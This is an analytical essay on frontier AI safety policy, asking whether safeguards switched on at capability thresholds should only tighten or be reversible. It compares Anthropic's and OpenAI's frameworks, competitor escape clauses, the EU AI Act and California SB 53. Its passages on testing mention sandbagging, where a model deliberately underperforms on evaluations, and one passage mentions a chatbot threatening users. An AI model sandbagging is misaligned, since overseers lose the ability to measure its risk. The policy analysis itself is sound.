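# One-way ratchets versus reversible triggers in frontier AI safety policy

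## What a safety trigger is and how a safeguard can be lowered

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a model's dangerous abilities to the protections around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI safety non-profit METR. Most of the twelve promise to strengthen protections once a model can do a specified dangerous thing.

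Should a developer ever lower a safeguard that it switched on because a model was, or might have been, dangerous? If so, what evidence or event should permit the change, and should the developer have to write that condition down in advance?

### From a threat to a safeguard

Suppose a developer has trained a language model that knows laboratory biology well. The developer's staff worry that the model could help a novice, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree and no experience handling pathogens, make a biological weapon.

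Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm, by what route, and at which step an AI model would make the difference. For example, a novice might be able to buy the equipment and find the papers but keep failing at the bench, where an experienced colleague would spot the mistake. The danger is then an AI model that can replace the colleague, and a test of textbook knowledge would miss it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger gets full tracking only if it passes five checks. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must either happen immediately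 or be impossible to remedy.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets the relevant threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI sets its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which is help beyond what the tools of 2021 would give them. Neither threshold is a number, so somebody has to judge whether test results amount to significant help, and people can reopen that judgement later, in either direction.

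xAI, the developer of Grok, does use a number. As METR records, it accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. But that figure describes the system as users meet it, with its protections running. A low answer rate is evidence that the refusals work. It gives no reason to think that the developer could do without them.

The developer then tests the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy starts with a quick check of whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. One sign is a gain on risk-related tests equal to a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The other is six months' worth of improvements in elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability during testing. In the full assessment, Anthropic's testers use versions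 of the model without trained refusals, because a thief or a clever user might get around the refusals. They also allow for the tools, further training and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could add, and forecast how far the results will rise before the next round of testing. Elicitation fails if the model is sandbagging, or performing below its real ability on the test. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

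Unless Anthropic's staff can show that the biology model is far enough below the threshold, the company acts as though the model has crossed it and applies the protections, even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic foresaw that this could go on for a substantial period with a model that was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk. Some limit what users can get from the model. For example, a misuse classifier reads questions and answers in real time and blocks those that look like weapons work. Other safeguards protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifier. If these measures are not ready, Anthropic's 2025 policy permits faster or simpler interim ones that give the same assurance. If the company cannot put those in place either,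 it must withdraw the model from use. It must also pause training any model of equal or greater capability until its security standard is in place.

### Switching on and standing down

A trigger is the event or finding that switches a safeguard on. For the biology model, it could be a trial in which novices with the model clearly outperform novices without it, or the lack of a convincing result either way. In a precautionary activation, a developer switches a safeguard on because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, although no one has shown that it has.

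In May 2025, Anthropic applied the protections of its third safety level to its model Claude Opus 4, although it said it had not yet determined whether the model required them. The protections included classifiers against weapons-related requests, more than 100 security controls, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would use extra computing power and might occasionally block legitimate questions. It said it would keep testing and "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

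A stand-down lowers or removes a safeguard that is in force. A one-way ratchet forbids stand-downs, so the developer may raise safeguards but not lower them. A reversible trigger lets the developer stand a safeguard down after meeting conditions stated in advance. Each condition, called a reversal condition, is the evidence or event that permits the stand-down. Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4 amounts to a reversible trigger with an incomplete reversal condition. It states which finding matters but not which tests would establish it, who would check them, or whether the company would then act.

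The evidence needed to lower a safeguard also depends on whether it was activated as a precaution. If a trial has shown that the biology model helps novices, lowering the safeguard requires evidence strong enough to overturn that result. If the safeguard was precautionary, there is no result to overturn, only a gap in knowledge that further testing may or may not fill. A ratchet that treats the two cases alike makes a safeguard permanent even when the developer adopted it only because of early uncertainty about the model.

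### Four things that lowering can mean

People who argue about lowering a safeguard may mean different things by it. The simplest is reclassifying one model after new evidence. Suppose a better trial finds that novices with the biology model do no better than novices with a search engine. The developer then moves the model back below the threshold and removes the classifier. This changes the developer's estimate of the model but not its policy. The same procedure can move a model upwards. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the critical level of ability in cyberattack, then ran further evaluations, and announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that the model met it.

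A developer can also replace one safeguard with another that protects equally well. The classifier might block so many legitimate questions from vaccine researchers that the developer lets vetted laboratories use the model without it and relies on identity checks, access controls and stored logs instead. Anthropic's 2025 policy allows reduced safeguards for trusted users in this way, provided the company demonstrates that the alternative gives equivalent assurance. The developer can then maintain that protection is unchanged even though a safeguard is gone. That is true only if the measures are equivalent, and the developer making that claim also benefits from the swap.

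Ending a pause is different, because developers usually intend a pause to be temporary. If the developer stops training a successor to the biology model until it has secured the weights, the rule provides for training to resume once they are secure. The successor is no less dangerous than before, but other protections have replaced the pause.

Pauses differ in what ends them. OpenAI announced two in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Anthropic later moved the early training of its next model from November 2026 to January, as Scripps News reported in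 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, the company will then assess its progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. OpenAI's hold continues automatically if evidence is lacking, whereas Anthropic's delay ends unless the company extends it.

The remaining way to lower a safeguard is for the developer to remove the requirement from its policy, regardless of the model or its test results. The company then no longer has to run the classifier, even though the biology model is as capable as before and the company has added no new measure.

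A company can rewrite its safety policy in small or large ways. In May 2025, the month of the Opus 4 activation, Anthropic amended a footnote on the insiders against whom its third-level security standard must protect the weights. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, calls this a minor revision and the February 2026 edition a comprehensive rewrite. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that the February edition abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk, in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. This is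 weaker than a duty to pause, because the company can choose not to pause without breaking a promise.

Rewriting a safety framework does not always loosen it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came near the critical threshold.

An escape clause lets a developer lower its safeguards because a competitor is not applying comparable ones. It has much the same effect as a rewrite, but the developer prepares it in advance. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces, addresses the case where another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures. Unlike a reversal condition, which concerns the danger of the biology model, an escape clause can apply even when that danger has not changed.

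Because these acts are separate, a rule can be a ratchet for one of them and reversible for another. Two hypothetical policies for the biology model illustrate this. Under policy A, the company cannot remove the classifier from a model it still offers, but its board can amend the policy by a vote. Policy B requires a level of protection but lets the company choose the device. It allows a stand-down if a specified trial finds that the model does not help novices, but the company needs an outside body's consent to amend the policy. Both policies halt the training of a successor until the weights are secure.

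| Way of lowering | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify the model after a better trial | Forbidden | Allowed if the trial meets the stated standard |
| Replace the classifier with an equally protective measure | Forbidden | Allowed |
| End the training pause | Allowed once the weights are secure | Allowed once the weights are secure |
| Rewrite the policy | Allowed by a vote of the board | Allowed only with outside consent |

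Policy A is stricter for any single model. But if a company comes to find the classifier intolerable under policy A, its only way out is to rewrite the policy, and a rewrite can remove the duty for every model at once. Under policy B, the company can drop the classifier if evidence about the model supports doing so, but a change of mind by the board is harder to act on.

### One model, one developer or a whole industry

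Ratchets also differ in scope. A ratchet on one model applies only to that model, so the developer could comply fully and still release a near-identical successor without the classifier. The burden also ends when the developer retires the model.

A ratchet that covers all of a developer's models closes that gap, because the developer may not release a later model with the same ability in biology under less protection. It also lasts as long as the company does. Anthropic's 2025 rule on training also applied across models, although it was not a ratchet. Once one model needed the stronger security standard, the company could not train any model of equal or greater capability until it met that standard.

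A rule for a whole industry needs a law or an agreement among competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation for frontier developers that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed at which AI systems improve their successors. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, from People Matters, reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. OpenAI would let those limits change as confidence in safety techniques grows, so the proposal is not a ratchet.

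A rule's scope also affects the escape clause. A developer that binds only itself can cite a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to loosen its own. A rule that also binds the rival removes that reason, at least for the companies it covers.

### When a newer model arrives

The release of a better model does not by itself mean that last year's biology model no longer needs its classifier. OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 novices in 100 would succeed with those tools, 10 in 100 with the older model, and 25 in 100 with the newer one. The older model adds 8 successes in 100 both before and after the newer one appears. According to METR, Google DeepMind also measures against a baseline without generative AI.

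In the same comparison, Amazon's threshold requires help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. If those tools include other companies' AI models, the baseline can change. If the newer model is generally available without safeguards, a novice could reach 25 in 100 anyway, and a classifier on the older model would prevent very little. But if the newer model has a working classifier, the novice is back at 2 in 100, and an older model without safeguards becomes the best help available.

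The older model can also become more capable after release, without any change to its weights, as techniques for getting more out of it improve. A model below the threshold in spring may be above it by autumn. For this reason, Anthropic's 2025 policy made six months of such improvements a reason for further testing of both existing and new models.

If thorough tests put a newer model below the threshold, an older one is very probably below it too, provided the newer model is stronger in biology specifically and not just in general. If the newer model is above the threshold, that result doesn't show which side the older one is on, so the developer has to test the older model.

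## What company frameworks and laws say about lowering a safeguard

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, ASL-3, in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's technical account of the activation, says that it might return the model to ASL-2, the baseline for all its earlier models, if the model proved to be below the ASL-3 threshold. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves. It does not have to run ASL-3's real-time classifiers or its controls against more sophisticated criminal groups.

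Several results together had prompted the activation. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus. Some of Anthropic's outside red-teamers, experts who try to get dangerous help from a model, said it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold, so the precaution applied only to Opus 4.

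Anthropic set no evidence standard or deadline for a reversal and named no reviewer. It had also activated the protections partly to get practice in running and refining them, which gave it a reason to keep them even if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless.

Anthropic's general policy could have filled some of these gaps. Under the 2025 edition, staff who want to keep a model at ASL-2 must run the full assessment and find strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. The baseline is what an attacker with funding and up to a year could do using the online resources of 2023. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with reducing catastrophic risk, then decide. Before deploying the model, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

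This would be a demanding standard for lowering safeguards. But Anthropic wrote it for models that had not yet moved up to stricter safeguards, and did not say it would apply the same test to moving a model back down.

Other duties in the 2025 policy also apply mainly when safeguards are being raised. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, but did not promise to do so if that need later disappeared. It also promised to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. The stated purpose was to confirm that they were suitable and soundly implemented, which checks whether they work more than whether the model still needs them.

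The terms are clearer for individual customers. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from some classifier blocks after checking that it is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Monitoring continues during the exemption, and Anthropic reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on if it finds misuse or use outside the agreed scope. A vaccine laboratory can therefore know roughly what it must show to have a safeguard lowered and what would bring it back, whereas nobody had comparable information about Opus 4 as a whole.

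### Anthropic's floor since 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which no longer organises its promises around safety levels. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as a floor, and in version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, it still promises to "maintain or improve on" them for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the ones Anthropic first used, and continued searches for jailbreaks, the prompting techniques that get around a model's protections. Anthropic may change the specific measures if the replacements are equally or more robust, and it will publish updates in its periodic Risk Reports.

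A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. For these models, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

This is close to a one-way ratchet on the strength of protection. Anthropic can replace a classifier with a better one but cannot go below the level of May 2025. It also says it expects to carry out these plans whatever other companies do. However, the floor applies only to models above the threshold, so it would no longer cover Opus 4 if Anthropic concluded that the model could not significantly help a novice.

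Anthropic can also move the threshold. The 2025 wording covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 wording omits radiological and nuclear weapons and requires that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research since the previous report. Even if the minimum safeguards stay the same, they can therefore cover more or fewer models from one edition to the next.

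The floor is also lower than Anthropic had earlier expected for the most dangerous models. In 2025, it expected that a model able to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme would need a fourth level of protection, ASL-4, which it had yet to define. In 2026, for the roughly comparable threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations alone, because a developer that paused while others went ahead could leave the world less safe. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

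### When a competitor does less

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained a reversal condition and an escape clause. It defined safety levels by risk relative to a baseline, so a model that needed ASL-3 protection could drop to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a race to the bottom.

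Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to halt development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, though only in consultation with governments.

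Anthropic's second policy, from October 2024, made the escape clause much easier to invoke. Anthropic can use it if a competitor fails to apply equivalent safeguards and the competitor's actions pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasons that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it might lower its required safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, but it could do this lobbying after lowering its safeguards. Under the 2023 clause, it would have consulted governments before acting. The 2025 edition keeps the 2024 clause as a footnote to the rule on how the board amends the policy.

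OpenAI's clause, in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, has more conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or developed a system at one of OpenAI's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

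Suppose a rival releases a biology model with no safeguards except a ban on users it catches making weapons. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could drop its real-time classifier, but would have to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's ban. Anthropic's footnote sets no such limit. But OpenAI's limit would fall if the least careful developer loosened its safeguards further.

In ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI does not repeat the conditions of its escape clause for these decisions. In principle, a rival's weak safeguards could influence which measures OpenAI thinks sufficient, without it publicly acknowledging that it has lowered anything.

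Google DeepMind's position in the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* was closer to conditional cooperation. DeepMind said that some mitigations lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers apply them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It gave no procedure for deciding when others had fallen short.

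Under the old footnote, Anthropic's full safeguards were binding unless it could point to a reckless competitor. In 2026, Anthropic changed this, and it now commits to following its industry-wide recommendations only in scenarios where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. When Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, the stronger measures are therefore optional, whereas the old rule kept them in place. The ASL-3 floor does not depend on what other developers do.

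Neither Anthropic's old footnote nor OpenAI's clause requires the company to restore its safeguards if the competitor later adopts some. A temporary lapse by one developer could therefore lead another to lower its safeguards permanently.

### Reclassifying a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework has no clause on withdrawing a danger level once the company has assigned it. Before a model's release, staff run automated tests, and for each test OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not if the scores stayed below the chosen levels, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. The group may use its judgement on all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

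This procedure does not forbid retesting a model and moving it to a lower level. But the occasions OpenAI lists for further testing all suggest greater danger. They include a new frontier model, a significant change in how the company offers an existing one, and an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better techniques may later reveal more capability. On that view, a weaker result alone cannot show that an earlier, stronger one was wrong.

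OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, would make the decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members and can act without it. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to publish its findings and reasoning for major deployments, but the framework would not clearly require an announcement if OpenAI lowered a safeguard on a model already on sale without a new deployment. The escape clause does require one, so OpenAI has committed more firmly to announcing that it has loosened a safeguard because of a competitor than because of new evidence.

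OpenAI's main safeguard for models at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Together, these provisions require OpenAI to write the standard and then meet it before continuing work on such a model. The pause therefore has a reversal condition, but OpenAI both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it.

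OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cyberattack on September 1, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. It had apparently not published the rewrite by early October, so the public cannot yet know whether the new text will include a way to withdraw a designation or keep the escape clause.

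On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. The announcement described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026). In the new document, OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. It does not similarly record what would make it reconsider a decision to treat a model as dangerous.

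### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a reversible trigger with written terms. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 52, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, and the provider can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

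Under the EU AI Act, a provider can ask the European Commission to reassess whether its model should still be designated as posing systemic risk. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation, and its request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it does reassess, it applies the criteria in an annex to the Act, and if it keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

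If Anthropic had used similar terms for Opus 4, the public would have known when the company could first reconsider, what kind of reasons it needed and who outside Anthropic would decide. But Article 52 concerns a model's legal status, not any particular safeguard. A provider that wins its case no longer has the extra duties but may keep running its classifier. If its case fails, it can still replace the classifier with another measure that adequately reduces the risk.

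This route is for models that the Commission itself has designated. The Act also presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider of such a model can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Signatories write their own safety framework and keep it up to date. Whenever they change it, they must record how and why in a changelog and give the Commission's AI Office access to the new version within five business days. The Code does not prohibit weakening a framework, but signatories must keep theirs at least up to the state of the art, which limits how far they can loosen it while competitors keep stronger protections.

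In its account of its duties under the Code, OpenAI says it will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or a change in the model's capabilities, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it will also consider every six months whether an update is necessary. Evidence that a model is less dangerous than its developer thought does not by itself require a new report.

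California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, review it at least once a year and follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, whether the change tightens or loosens the framework. The Act sets no standard of evidence for the justification, and no official has to approve the change. But the state can seek a civil penalty from a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a company that wants to drop a safeguard has good reason to amend the framework first.

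California's 30-day limit is looser than Anthropic's promise in its 2025 policy to publish any new version before it took effect. A company that followed only the California rule could lower a safeguard and explain the change up to 30 days later.

It also matters which document the law applies to. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* is the one California requires, and treats the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the escape clause, as separate. On that reading, OpenAI could loosen the *Preparedness Framework* without having to justify the change under California law, as long as the change did not affect the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic likewise says it uses separate compliance documents for legal requirements that differ from its own policy.

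The legal document still limits OpenAI. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm. It also has no exception for a competitor's behaviour. If OpenAI used the competitor exception in the *Preparedness Framework*, it would still have to keep a model's remaining risk within the levels that OpenAI itself sets under the legal document, or amend that document and justify the change.

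### Terms for lowering, side by side

OpenAI's two frameworks and Anthropic's 2025 policy contain no example of a company publicly lowering a safeguard on a particular model. This is only weak evidence that no company has lowered one, because among these documents only OpenAI's escape clause expressly requires the company to announce it.

| Text | What the developer can lower | On what evidence | Who decides | Publicity |
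|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 activation, 2025 | ASL-3 protections on one model | A finding that the model is below the threshold, with no test named | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, escape clause, 2025 | Required safeguards | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Not stated in the clause; the board approves policy changes | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
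| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Specific measures, but not overall strength | Replacement is equally or more robust | Anthropic | Updates in Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, escape clause, 2025 | Safeguards in one area of capability | Confirmed release or development by a competitor, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | OpenAI's leadership, subject to the board | Public acknowledgement |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Designation as a model with systemic risk | Objective, detailed and new reasons, after six months | European Commission | Public list of models |
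| EU Code of Practice | The signatory's framework | Reasons for the change, with the framework still at the state of the art | The signatory | Changelog, and access for the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The developer's published framework | A justification, with no set standard | The developer | New text and justification within 30 days |

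## The case for safeguards that only tighten

None of these texts rules out ever lifting a safeguard, so the case for doing so has to be assembled from arguments made for other purposes. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) objects to Anthropic's competitor clause because the decision to abandon vital guardrails "should never be left to the discretion of competing labs". But Ayobami proposes a regulator with legal powers, which could still allow a safeguard to be lifted. Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic's February 2026 policy for abandoning commitments the company had made. This is not a demand for a ratchet either, because a company can keep a commitment that includes an exit.

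A ratchet can be strict or moderate. Under a strict ratchet, once the biology model has a classifier, the developer must keep that classifier for as long as it offers the model. Under a moderate ratchet, the developer may replace the classifier with something that protects at least as well, but good results in a new trial don't justify removing it. Policy A in the earlier comparison applies a strict ratchet to the classifier, while Anthropic's ASL-3 floor is closer to the moderate version.

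### Pressure to loosen

A misuse classifier on a biology model costs its developer money every day, because it uses computing power and blocks harmless questions from paying customers. Those customers complain, and the sales staff can add up the lost contracts. The benefit, a weapon that nobody built, is harder to observe. When the developer discusses loosening the classifier, people in favor can name customers and cite lost sales, while people opposed can offer only an estimate of the harm it prevents.

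Competition adds to the pressure. Ayobami argues that under voluntary frameworks, cautious companies slow down while less scrupulous ones go as fast as they can, and the cautious ones may then give way to survive commercially. One of Ayobami's examples is Microsoft's launch of an AI search engine in February 2023, when chief executive Satya Nadella declared that a race was starting. Shortly afterwards, the company's chatbot threatened users. This is evidence of a hasty launch, but not of a company loosening an existing safeguard.

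Each loosening can look reasonable on its own. Suppose the classifier lets through 5 in 100 dangerous requests, and the developer's rule allows any change that raises this figure by no more than a tenth. One change can raise it to 5.5, and ten can raise it to about 13 without breaking the rule.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, uses the term "risk creep" for a related process that involves models from many developers rather than one company relaxing its own protections. If each developer judges a model only by the risk it adds to what is already available, each may release something slightly more dangerous than the last, and the small increases compound. An irresponsible release can also shift the baseline for everyone.

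Risk creep could affect safeguards through a Google provision that the Forum cites. The provision allows Google to adjust the security level for a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of other widely available models, and if those models have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. Once several such models are on the market, developers can use each one as a reason to relax security on the next.

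A developer can prevent this kind of drift without banning stand-downs by measuring every change against the original classifier instead of the latest one. The second change in the example would then already break the rule. The Forum calls this kind of fixed reference point a static historical standard and has several reservations about never adjusting it. It could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and developers might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI.

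The Forum represents the companies that would bear the cost, so its reservations should carry somewhat less weight. But the point about sustaining a fixed standard is hard to dismiss, because the pressure that weakens a safeguard can also undo the rule that protects it. Pressure does not always lead to looser safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model, both at some commercial cost.

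### What a test can show

If a biology model guides a novice through a difficult laboratory step even once, its testers know that it can. They learn much less from a failure, which is why OpenAI treats a round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

Ayobami's proposed risk levels have the same lopsided structure. A model belongs in a level if it can do any one of the tasks listed for that level, or any unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence. One demonstration is therefore enough to move a model up, and it stays at a lower level only if it fails at all of these tasks, including the unlisted ones.

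Even a long run of failures leaves room for doubt. If testers make 60 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. After 300 failures, the limit is about 1 in 100. These limits apply only to the method the testers used, so a better one might succeed far more often. They are meaningless if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

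Repeated testing makes a developer more likely to relax safeguards by mistake. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5 per cent of the time. If the developer runs it ten times and relaxes safeguards after any pass, the chance of a mistake rises to 40 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. Under a strict ratchet the chance is zero, because the developer can't relax safeguards whatever the result.

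However, the thresholds in these frameworks require more than a single success. A developer needs something like a trial with novices to establish that a model gives them significant help, and the trial may not show whether it does. When a developer adopted a safeguard as a precaution, as with Opus 4, there is no finding of danger to overturn.

Developers already rely on negative results, as Anthropic did when it left Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower safety level. If such results can justify leaving a classifier off, defenders of a ratchet must explain why similar evidence could never justify switching one off. They can reply that a model with an active safeguard has usually shown some sign of danger, so a clean result should be less persuasive. That is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence and to count every test attempt, not only the successful one, but it does not show that no evidence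 could be enough.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The Frontier Model Forum lists irreversibility among the features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. The harm could be instantaneous or permanent, and it typically comes without adequate warning signs, so developers may have no time to react. The Forum concludes that developers should act preventively, and in some cases restrict a model until safeguards are adequate. It doesn't argue that safeguards should never be relaxed.

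Another argument for a ratchet is that wrongly removing a safeguard can do more lasting harm than wrongly keeping one. If the developer keeps a classifier that the biology model doesn't need, the developer can refine it, for example by training it to recognise vaccine research. If the developer removes a classifier that the model did need, somebody may have a weapon before anyone notices, and switching the classifier back on will not help. The difference is greater for the security of the weights, because no control that the developer restores later can recover a stolen copy.

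But refining a classifier so that it blocks fewer researchers means changing what it blocks. A strict ratchet would forbid that change, or at least require someone to decide whether it weakened anything, so the comparison supports only the moderate version. The strict version would also require the developer to keep running an old classifier after building a better one, and to pay for both.

Excess caution can also do permanent harm. As the Forum points out, research abilities that help with drug discovery are closely related to those that could help with biological weapons. If a classifier delays a treatment by two years, refining it later will not help the patients who died in the meantime. Such losses are probably much smaller than the worst outcome of a missed danger, but they are more likely. A developer that knows it can never remove a safeguard may also hesitate to adopt it.

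When a harm would be permanent, a developer should be more confident before removing a safeguard, but it should not have to rule out every chance of that harm. If any remaining chance were enough to keep a classifier running, it would also be enough to require one on Sonnet 4 and every weaker model.

### A rule that outsiders can check

To check whether the developer has kept its word under a strict ratchet, a journalist needs to find out only whether the classifier was running last year and whether it is running now. Under a reversible trigger, she also has to find out how the developer ran the trial, how hard the testers tried, and whether the results met the written condition. The developer holds most of that information.

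Ayobami gives two reasons to worry about this. Google DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council reviews how the company carries out its framework. And Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's abilities and limits, although it had promised to report that kind of information. Anyone could notice the missing card without expertise.

However, a safeguard can weaken without disappearing. The developer can keep a classifier running but lower its sensitivity, narrow the list of blocked topics or exempt more customers. To catch this, the journalist would need a measure of the classifier's strength, and for that she would again have to rely on the developer's tests.

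Under the moderate version, the developer may also claim that a replacement is as strong as the original. It then has to show that attackers will not get past the new measure more easily than the old one. This is as hard to prove as the claim that the biology model cannot help a novice, because both require showing that nobody can do something.

Ayobami proposes audits by government-accredited outside firms and mandatory reporting. These would make a ratchet easier to check, but they would do the same for a reversible trigger. An auditor who could compare two classifiers could probably also judge whether a trial had met a written condition.

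### Stand-downs that would not last

Suppose the developer spends nine months studying the biology model and finds that it is safe without the classifier. By then the developer is selling a newer model that does need one, so it has to run the classifier anyway, and the stand-down helps only the dwindling number of people who use the old model. On this view, a ratchet gives up very little, because even a justified stand-down would soon be out of date.

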